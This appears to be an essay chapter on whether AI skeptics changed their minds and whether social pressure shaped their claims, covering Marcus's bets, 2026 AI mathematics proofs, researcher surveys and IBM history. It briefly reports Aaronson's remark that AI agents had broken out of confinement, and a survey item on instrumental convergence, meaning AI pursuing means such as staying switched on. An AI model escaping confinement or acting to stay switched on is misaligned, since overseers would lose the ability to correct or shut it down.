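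LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what happens in the physical world from video and other sensory data. He has kept his claim and built a company on it, which gives him a financial reason to go on believing it. If the company succeeds where language models stay weak, for example in household robots, he will have been right about something important. Models still have trouble with pictures, which is some evidence in his favor.

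### Marcus's wagers

Both sides quote Gary Marcus selectively. He wrote in The New Yorker in 2012 that deep learning was a better ladder, but that "a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". In slides for a 2023 talk at the International Monetary Fund, he recalled that ridiculing his skepticism had become a meme by May 2022, then listed what changed by the end of that year, starting with companies scaling back their promises about driverless cars. He was right to doubt the companies' dates, but his skepticism about the technology did not hold, since driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

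Marcus's clearest success came against Elon Musk. In 2024 Musk guessed that an AI smarter than any one human would exist by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against it in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk's date passed without such a system. Models in December 2025 did well on many exams but still could not do many things that ordinary adults do easily.

Marcus also wrote down what would count against him. In June 2022, Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) described in Fortune a wager over Musk's forecasts. Its test tasks included writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting arbitrary written proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Others joined in, bringing the stake to $500,000, but Musk did not reply. At the end of 2024, Marcus agreed to another bet, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher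 who had recently left OpenAI. Under the terms they published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus pays $2,000 to a charity if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage pays $20,000 if it cannot. A panel of judges will decide the outcome.

These terms are much better than most arguments about AI because they include a date, a threshold and judges to apply it. They also let us see which of Marcus's doubts have weakened. The proof task looked remote in 2022, but in 2026 models routinely wrote proofs that a computer could check, including one of about 17 million lines. The word "arbitrary" in the task sets a high standard, and only the judges can settle the bet, but few people would now choose that task as an example of what machines cannot do.

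### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of the evidence explanation because the results are public and a proof is either valid or not. There is also a record of what practitioners thought and when. In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, described how GPT-5 helped him with a proof, but wrote that AI "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto put the current models at "about the level of a contest problem", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

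Both men were describing models that existed when they spoke. Their remarks became out of date very quickly:

- On May 20 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points in the plane. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and noted that mathematicians improved on the result within weeks.
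- In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The proof built on years of work by human mathematicians, and the people involved dispute who contributed what.
- On October 6 OpenAI released more than 370 results. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems no practical method can do even slightly better than the standard approximate one.
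- On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread out almost as if chance had placed them.

The last two came with code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community confirmed within a day that the code proves the hypothesis. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the community's statement of "full confidence" in it.

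### What mathematicians and skeptics said afterward

Aaronson withdrew his doubt in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026). He recalled that skeptics twenty years earlier said they would worry once AI agents broke out of confinement and solved famous mathematical problems. Both had now happened, he wrote, so he was worried. He called his view "merely the conservative, skeptical position of 2006," brought up to date. He was describing the 2006 position from memory, so this account is less reliable than his dated statement from 2025. He said plainly that he had been wrong, though he was still asking himself why. He also scorned the "neverending shell game" of people who ask to be woken for the next achievement and then deny that it counts.

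Some researchers found the evidence persuasive only when it came from their own field. Henry Yuen, a theorist of quantum computing, had followed earlier announcements with interest. Then a batch of results announced in August included a solution to a problem he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, wrote that this batch "hits home in a way the previous announcements did not". This is a reasonable response, since experts can judge how hard a problem is only in areas they know.

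Other mathematicians shifted from asking whether AI could prove theorems to asking whether anyone could learn from its proofs. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. She did not doubt the theorem, which she had always believed, but she said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and called its central construction "alien craziness".

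The complaint applied in an extreme form to the Riemann proof, because Alpöge published only the code. He first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted this was a joke and the true figure was about 60,000.

The philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede went further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight, so the AI results do not qualify. The article's introduction calls this a "radical new definition". It looks like the AI effect, since the new definition excludes AI results just after they met the old one.

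But the concern behind it is older. When a computer helped prove the four-color theorem in 1976, philosophers argued over whether a proof that nobody could check by hand was really a proof. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the aim of mathematics is human understanding. In June 2026, months before the largest results, Lauren Williams of Harvard told The Washington Post that people wrongly imagine mathematicians pulling conjectures from a box and trying to prove them (*For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). Anyone who valued understanding before 2026 can consistently ask for it now. That consistency doesn't extend to denying that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, because the word "proof" had long covered arguments whose correctness only a machine could confirm.

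The complaint may also be temporary. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked an earlier AI proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson expected people to take years to unpack the full proof.

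Aaronson used "stochastic parrots" in his title as a joke at the skeptics' expense, but many readers took it literally. They asked how he could use such a demeaning phrase for systems that had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, and he had to add a note explaining the irony. A count of the phrase would wrongly include him among the skeptics.

Two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* But Alpöge had guided the model for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of mathematics, which have no equivalent in medicine or business. He compared the proof with Deep Blue's victory, a feat of brute force that did not generalize. He concluded that current AI is still not trustworthy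 enough for many uses or profitable enough to justify the investment.

His point about verification is good, because progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, and contract negotiations have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. The point about human guidance applies to the Riemann proof but not to the year as a whole, because most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to the Quanta reporting that Torres summarizes.

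The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while a version of the model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis also writes software and summarizes contracts. It is fair to say that Marcus narrowed his doubt about mathematical reasoning, kept his doubt about general intelligence and put more weight on the question of worth. He gave reasons for each step but did not mention that his 2022 list had included formal proofs.

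### What a few famous critics can show

Some skeptics do change their minds. Hofstadter, Chollet and Aaronson each publicly gave up a doubt soon after a specific result, and each named that result as the reason. These cases also show several patterns that a count of phrases would miss. For instance, when Hofstadter gave up his doubt about chess, he also came to see chess as a weaker test of intelligence.

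These cases cannot show how common such changes are, because the critics are all famous, and critics become famous partly by reversing their views dramatically or by never changing their minds. People who change their minds quietly tend to stop writing about the subject. If 60 of 100 critics changed their minds and 50 of those 60 then turned to other topics, a survey of those still publishing would find 40 who kept their doubts and 10 who gave them up. It would suggest that only one in five had changed their minds, when the true share was three in five.

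The reason someone gives in public for changing their mind may also differ from their real reason. Hofstadter's change came in the same months that hundreds of experts were signing statements about AI risk, and nobody can tell from his words alone how much they influenced him. A better study would pick its critics from an old list, such as people who wrote skeptical articles in a particular year, before finding out what any of them said later. It would then have to trace the ones who had gone quiet.

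### Citing the failures of older models

Some researchers also keep citing AI failures that newer systems have overcome. Samuel Bowman of New York University complained of this in a 2021 paper, *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*. One of his examples was a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to each passage in a reading test. The average score of 16 programs fell from 75% to 36%. Later papers cited the result as a fact about language technology in general, although newer programs handled such sentences much better.

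Bowman thought that understating AI was as harmful as overstating it. People who have used a good system will stop trusting researchers who tell them that it cannot work, and those researchers will be unprepared if capable systems cause harm. He blamed the understatement partly on researchers' worthy wish to counter hype. Citing an old failure in this way also brings a scientist no disapproval from colleagues who share that wish.

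Since then, evidence of AI failures has gone out of date faster. Critics widely quoted a trial METR reported in July 2025, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. The programmers had used tools from early 2025, and in February 2026 METR said AI was probably making programmers faster by then. The 2026 reanalysis of Apple's altered arithmetic problems covered 20 of the original models, none newer than 2024. Reusing those models was a sensible way to check Apple's statistics, but readers can learn little from the results about today's models.

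The delay matters more as progress speeds up. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a model that is a year old when a paper about it appears can complete tasks only about a tenth as long as the newest model can. A year's delay would have made a much smaller difference in 2021, when progress was slower. A fresh count of citations would show how often writers still leave out the date. They could avoid the problem by giving the model's name and release date in the same sentence as its failure.

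## Did social pressure shape what skeptics said?

Samuel Bowman pointed out that scientists risk little by understating what AI can do in front of colleagues wary of hype. Employees of companies that sell AI may risk even less by overstating it. Published texts rarely show how much such pressure mattered, because people seldom admit in writing to telling an audience what it wants to hear. The most useful cases let us compare a public statement with the speaker's private opinion or interests.

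### What IBM told its customers

IBM had a commercial reason to play down how clever its machines were. According to IT Jungle (2014), a trade publication, news of the Dartmouth workshop made customers fear that a computer would replace them. Orders for the IBM 701 dried up, IBM announced that it would suspend AI research, and its salesmen told clients that "computers can only do what we program them to do". This chronology cannot be right, because IBM had announced the 701's successor in 1954, two years before the workshop.

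The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, confirms part of the story. IBM's Nathaniel Rochester helped write the Dartmouth proposal, and IBM welcomed John McCarthy to its laboratories afterward. The company's interest then declined. Work on checkers and chess continued, but an internal report from about 1960 took a strong position against broad support for AI. If IBM had privately expected a great deal from AI while telling customers the opposite, we would expect its internal papers to be more enthusiastic than what its salesmen told customers. This report was not, although a company can decline to fund research for reasons other than doubt.

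Arthur Samuel, who wrote the checkers program, was a consultant to IBM's director of research when he spoke to Burck for the 1964 Fortune article. Although the program consistently beat him by then, he still insisted that a machine could do nothing until someone had shown it how, so people would stay on top. But he also expected that within about twenty years businessmen might discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees, and that programs would design more powerful machines. These bold forecasts are some evidence against the idea that he was trying to calm customers.

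In the same article, Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years. The contrast between a university optimist and an IBM consultant fits the theory that IBM's interest in sales shaped what its people said. But while IBM may have spread Samuel's argument widely, Douglas Hartree had already made it in 1949, and Lovelace had made it a century earlier.

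### Avoiding the name "AI"

Funding cuts that began in 1974 gave researchers their own reason to choose words carefully. For a decade afterward, many called their work "machine learning" or "pattern recognition" instead of AI, according to Ballatore and Natale (2023) in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*. But Thomas Haigh's figures on the growth of the main American society for AI researchers make it unlikely that most researchers abandoned the name.

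The evidence for later years is better. In 2005 John Markoff wrote in The New York Times that at the field's low point some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like "wild-eyed dreamers". Two years later The Economist reported that the phrase "voice recognition" put investors off because, like "artificial intelligence", it reminded them of systems that had not worked as promised. Researchers who wanted money had good reason to use other names for their work even in the 2000s.

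A change of name is not always a sign of fear, however. The National Research Council notes that many engineers who built intelligent systems with statistics or pattern recognition did not think of themselves as AI researchers. "Machine learning" is also a more precise name for programs that learn from data. To show that social pressure caused the change, a historian would have to find people who did the same work under both names and compare their grant proposals with their letters.

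People who avoided the term "AI" did not necessarily doubt the technology. An engineer who called dictation software "pattern recognition" may have expected as much from it as one who called it AI. If we count only articles that mention AI, we miss engineers who stopped using the term but kept the same opinions.

### Talking about general AI before 2010

Talking about general AI carried a larger social penalty. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that discussing it in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe". He remembered a lot of eye-rolling at conferences even in 2010. Founders of successful companies tend to enjoy recalling how many people doubted them, so his account needs support from other sources.

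Most AI researchers seem to have thought that machines could match people, even though talking about it could damage a reputation. Most respondents to Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 expected machines to match or surpass people eventually, as did most of the senior researchers whom Oren Etzioni polled in 2016.

The eye-rolling may still have been sincere. A researcher could expect human-level AI by 2050 and still laugh at someone who claimed to be building it in 2005. The surveys also came a few years after the period Legg described. Neural networks had begun to succeed by then, and some respondents may have become more optimistic.

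### How a proof about perceptrons became a verdict on neural networks

Social pressure sometimes makes a valid but narrow criticism seem much broader. The best-documented example concerns the perceptron, an early neural network that Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

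In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that such machines could not do certain tasks. The simplest is "exclusive or", in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*:

1. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so *t* is at least 0.
2. With only one input on, the output must be 1, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*.
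3. With both inputs on, the total is *a* + *b*, which is greater than 2*t* and therefore greater than *t*. The machine outputs 1 when it should output 0.

No choice of weights can avoid this, but a second layer of units can. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and a final unit outputs 1 only when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile," not a proof that larger networks were useless, and said that confirming or rejecting this judgment was an important research problem.

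People nevertheless came to read the book as proof that neural networks could make no further progress. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, traces that reading to the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach that built programs out of explicit symbols and rules. Symbolic AI had become an institution with its own authorities and way of distributing money. Olazaran finds that researchers in the area had considerable room to interpret the results differently. When neural networks returned in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the official history.

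Papert also found the new version too simple. In his essay *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert site, he says that it gave him a part in a romantic story with echoes of a fairy tale, which probably made neural networks more exciting. In the story, a jealous sister science sends him and Minsky as huntsmen to kill her rival so that she can keep the Pentagon's money. He admits that some hostility lay behind the book, and that he and Minsky had thought the field was wasting money and effort on perceptrons.

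Evidence also played a part. In 1969 nobody had a practical, widely known method for training networks with several layers, and computers were slow, so even an impartial official might have funded other work. Social pressure best explains the step from "one layer cannot do this" to "neural networks cannot do this", because the book offered no proof of the broader claim. The people who gained from that step were mostly AI enthusiasts who doubted only neural networks.

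### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

It is harder to find out what colleagues think than to look up Minsky and Papert's proof. In the classic study of pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge one another's beliefs, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller surveyed Princeton undergraduates about campus drinking. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs three of their 1993 surveys with 468 students in all, reports that students rated themselves as less comfortable with drinking than they thought the average student was. Those who misjudged the norm in this way were also less inclined to act on their opinions and felt more alienated.

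If fear of looking foolish kept AI optimists quiet, researchers should overestimate their colleagues' skepticism. The best test of this is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. It ran in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The analysis covers 327 people, about 5% of those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with each one, choosing from five ranges such as 40% to 60%.

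| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Some model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power | 51% | 49% |
| Scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Tests that use only text can measure how well a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| Most research published in NLP is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |

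On machine understanding, the question closest to the old dispute about machine thought, researchers estimated their colleagues' views almost perfectly. Their largest error in the survey was on scaling, where they greatly overestimated their colleagues' enthusiasm. If optimists had been hiding their views, researchers would probably have underestimated it instead. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public conversation about ever larger models did not reflect what the field as a whole believed.

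Part of the pattern may come from guessing. People who have no idea tend to choose the middle range, which makes unpopular opinions look more popular than they are and popular ones less so. All three wrong guesses in the table are close to 50%. But guessing cannot explain the answers about linguistic theory. Half the respondents agreed that some important problems would require explicit representations of language structure, yet the average guess was at least 12 points lower, so respondents underestimated how many colleagues shared this doubt about scaling.

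The survey's respondents were mostly American and mostly academic, and 37% had heard about it through Twitter, where a few confident people can sound like a majority. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors on average.

Newer studies point weakly in the same direction. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers about AI with subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from a point of view. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that such a system would exist by 2034, and researchers tended to think their colleagues' forecasts were earlier than they really were. They judged their colleagues accurately when the question fixed the probability and asked for a year, so the error depended on the wording.

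In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about conscious AI, specialists in the subject expected their peers to give a 42% chance of digital minds by 2040. The actual median was 50.5%, though the difference was not statistically significant. Professional forecasters, by contrast, overestimated their peers' confidence. Neither study is about machine intelligence itself, and researchers may know less about their colleagues' opinions on consciousness than about their opinions on scaling.

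For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers from several fields about intelligence between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. About 45% thought at least most of their peers shared their notion of intelligence, 20% thought they were in the minority, and 35% were unsure. The answers can't show pluralistic ignorance about AI, because two people can share a definition of intelligence and disagree about whether a machine meets it.

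The survey results show a possible source of pressure. About 56% of students called current systems intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Senior researchers hire people and review papers, so a student may have good reason to keep quiet. But senior researchers have also seen more promises fail, which could explain the gap. The survey recorded what students believed but not whether they said it at work, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

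All these surveys began in 2022 or later. They show that recent researchers did not generally mistake their colleagues for skeptics, but we cannot infer from them whether researchers in 1975 or 2005 did.

### What skeptical and worried experts have read

People can also disagree because they belong to groups that read different things. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in AI. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry and roughly ten were AI safety researchers. Most of the survey's statements concerned whether advanced AI is dangerous, so the skeptics here are people who doubt the danger. However, 42% of respondents also agreed that AI able to surpass the best human scientists was too far away to worry about.

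Field asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that figure covers only those who knew it well or fairly well.) Another idea was scalable oversight, or supervising AI on work that people can't easily check. Among those familiar with this idea, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

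Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the arguments. But familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated. The cause could also run the other way, because someone who thinks the risk is absurd has little reason to read about it. Many of the worried respondents also came from an AI safety fellowship, where they would have learned these terms.

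The survey also tested whether reading about AI risk changed people's opinions. Each respondent read a short passage, such as one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on AI risk or a Wired article that did not mention it, then answered the same questions again. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. This gives no support to the idea that skeptics would change their minds if someone explained the basic arguments to them. But it does not show that arguments are useless, because people read for only five minutes and only 87 got that far in the survey.

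The safety researchers knew somewhat less about standard machine-learning ideas than the other respondents did. Skeptics could use that to explain away the researchers' worry, just as the researchers could explain away skeptics' doubt by pointing to their unfamiliarity with safety.

### Pressure toward enthusiasm

Funders have usually rewarded optimism about AI. The Rockefeller Foundation was at first skeptical of the Dartmouth proposal and gave only $7,500, but after 1962 the Pentagon's research agency provided most of America's support for the field. According to the National Research Council, researchers encouraged by early successes described bold visions that became excessive claims as they reached the public. Researchers may not have needed to exaggerate much to get grants, since the agency set few specific objectives for AI in its large program at MIT.

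Today the pressure can work through technical vocabulary. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine words that have both a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one, such as "hallucination", "reasoning" and "alignment". Their example for "reasoning" is a well-known paper by Jason Wei and colleagues on having models write out intermediate steps. Its title states that the method elicits reasoning, but its text leaves open whether a network is "actually 'reasoning'". LaCroix and colleagues call this practice "glosslighting", which lets a company benefit from the excitement the everyday meaning creates, then fall back on the technical one when someone objects.

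They claim that incentives reward people for using these words, not that everyone who uses them means to deceive. Their evidence consists of examples, so it cannot show how much money the words attract or how many people they mislead. Skeptics' phrases can work the same way, as Kelsey Piper complained about "stochastic parrot" and similar phrases.

The study by Højer and colleagues offers a little evidence on whether people's interests shaped their opinions about AI. Only 16.2% of respondents wanted to create intelligent technology, and they were more likely than the rest to say that today's systems were intelligent. They may have been praising their own work, or they may have chosen that goal because they already thought it achievable.

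Critics inside laboratories have sometimes faced consequences for what they said. Joseph Weizenbaum later recalled that when Dreyfus was attacking AI at MIT in the 1960s, no one else in the AI community there would be seen eating lunch with Dreyfus. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after the dispute over the "stochastic parrots" paper. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms.

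These penalties do not always push people toward stronger claims about AI. In 2022 Google fired the engineer Blake Lemoine for breaking confidentiality rules after he said publicly that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient, a claim Google called unfounded. Less than two years earlier, Google had parted with a researcher who warned that language models did not understand what they wrote. A company benefits when customers think its product is capable, but not when they think it has feelings. IBM's salesmen seem to have made a similar distinction.

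### Explaining both sides in the same way

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor argued against using social pressure to explain only the opinions that turned out wrong. Under his principle of symmetry, which Natale and Ballatore followed, explanations of true and false beliefs use the same types of cause. If we say that astronomers accepted a correct theory because it was correct, and rejected another because of religion or ambition, we leave out part of the explanation. People who accepted the correct theory also had teachers, rivals and careers, and people who rejected it also had observations.

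Applied to AI, the principle requires looking for both evidence and interests behind each claim, whoever made it and however it turned out:

| Claim | Outcome | Evidence at the time | Interest or pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks are a dead end (1970s skeptics of neural networks) | Wrong | A proof about single-layer networks, and no good way to train larger ones | Rival researchers had the funding and authority |
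| No AI will be smarter than any person by the end of 2025 (Marcus) | Right | Models still failed many everyday tasks | He was known as a critic |
| Machines will do any human work by 1985 (Simon) | Wrong | Early programs proved theorems and solved puzzles | He had helped found the field |
| Language models will soon do advanced mathematics (AI companies) | Right | Scores on hard problems were rising fast | Companies wanted investors and customers |

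Every row has an entry in both of the last two columns, because filling in the last column only for the wrong claims could make it seem that wrong claims come from self-interest and correct ones from evidence.

Scientists themselves explain opposing views by personal factors, as the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay found when they interviewed 34 biochemists about a long controversy over how cells store energy. *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984) reports that the biochemists usually said experiments had led them to their own views, but attributed their opponents' views to stubbornness, ambition, personal dislike or a poor understanding of the experiments. Biochemists on different sides explained each other's views in this way. Many also expected the evidence to prevail eventually, so they thought personal factors would only delay acceptance of the truth.

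Both sides of the AI debate have questioned their opponents' motives, reasoning or knowledge. Turing attributed doubt partly to wounded pride when he discussed the "heads in the sand" objection. Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues called their opponents' retreats dogmatic, Richard Susskind called critics irrational, and Field suggested that skeptics don't know the literature. On the other side, Haigh and Salvaggio have explained warnings of extinction partly by companies' interest in sounding powerful, and Bender and Hanna put an accusation of profit-seeking in the title of *The AI Con*.

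Critics have interests too. They sell books and newsletters, and colleagues who dislike hype may reward them for attacking it. But interests don't always predict what people say. Sasha Luccioni, who co-wrote the paper on glosslighting, works for Hugging Face, an AI company. In Field's survey, people from industry were the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, as we might expect, but also the least inclined to say that safety work wastes time.

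### Why a social cause does not make a claim false

Knowing why someone believes a claim does not settle whether it is true. IBM's salesmen may have wanted to calm customers when they said that computers only follow their programs, but that was a good description of the machines they were selling. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

A speaker's interest in a claim does change how much we learn from hearing them make it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a new model can do a certain job, and the company says it can. If the company would say so 90% of the time whether or not it was true, the announcement gives you no information, and your estimate should stay at 50%. You should not lower it to 10% because the company has a motive. If the company would say so 90% of the time when it was true but only 60% of the time when it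 was false, your estimate should rise to 60%.

Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a well-known critic would admit a model can do a job if it can, and only a 3% chance if it can't. Hearing the admission should raise your estimate that the model can do the job from 50% to about 91%. François Chollet's announcement that o3 could adapt to new tasks deserved this extra weight, because he had argued six months earlier that language models had set the field back.

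A speaker's motives hardly matter when anyone can check the claim directly. Anthropic stood to gain from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge made with Claude, but Lean accepts or rejects each step of a proof regardless of who benefits. Motives matter most for claims that nobody can yet check, such as whether a machine understands or when human-level AI will arrive, and both skeptics and enthusiasts make many such claims.
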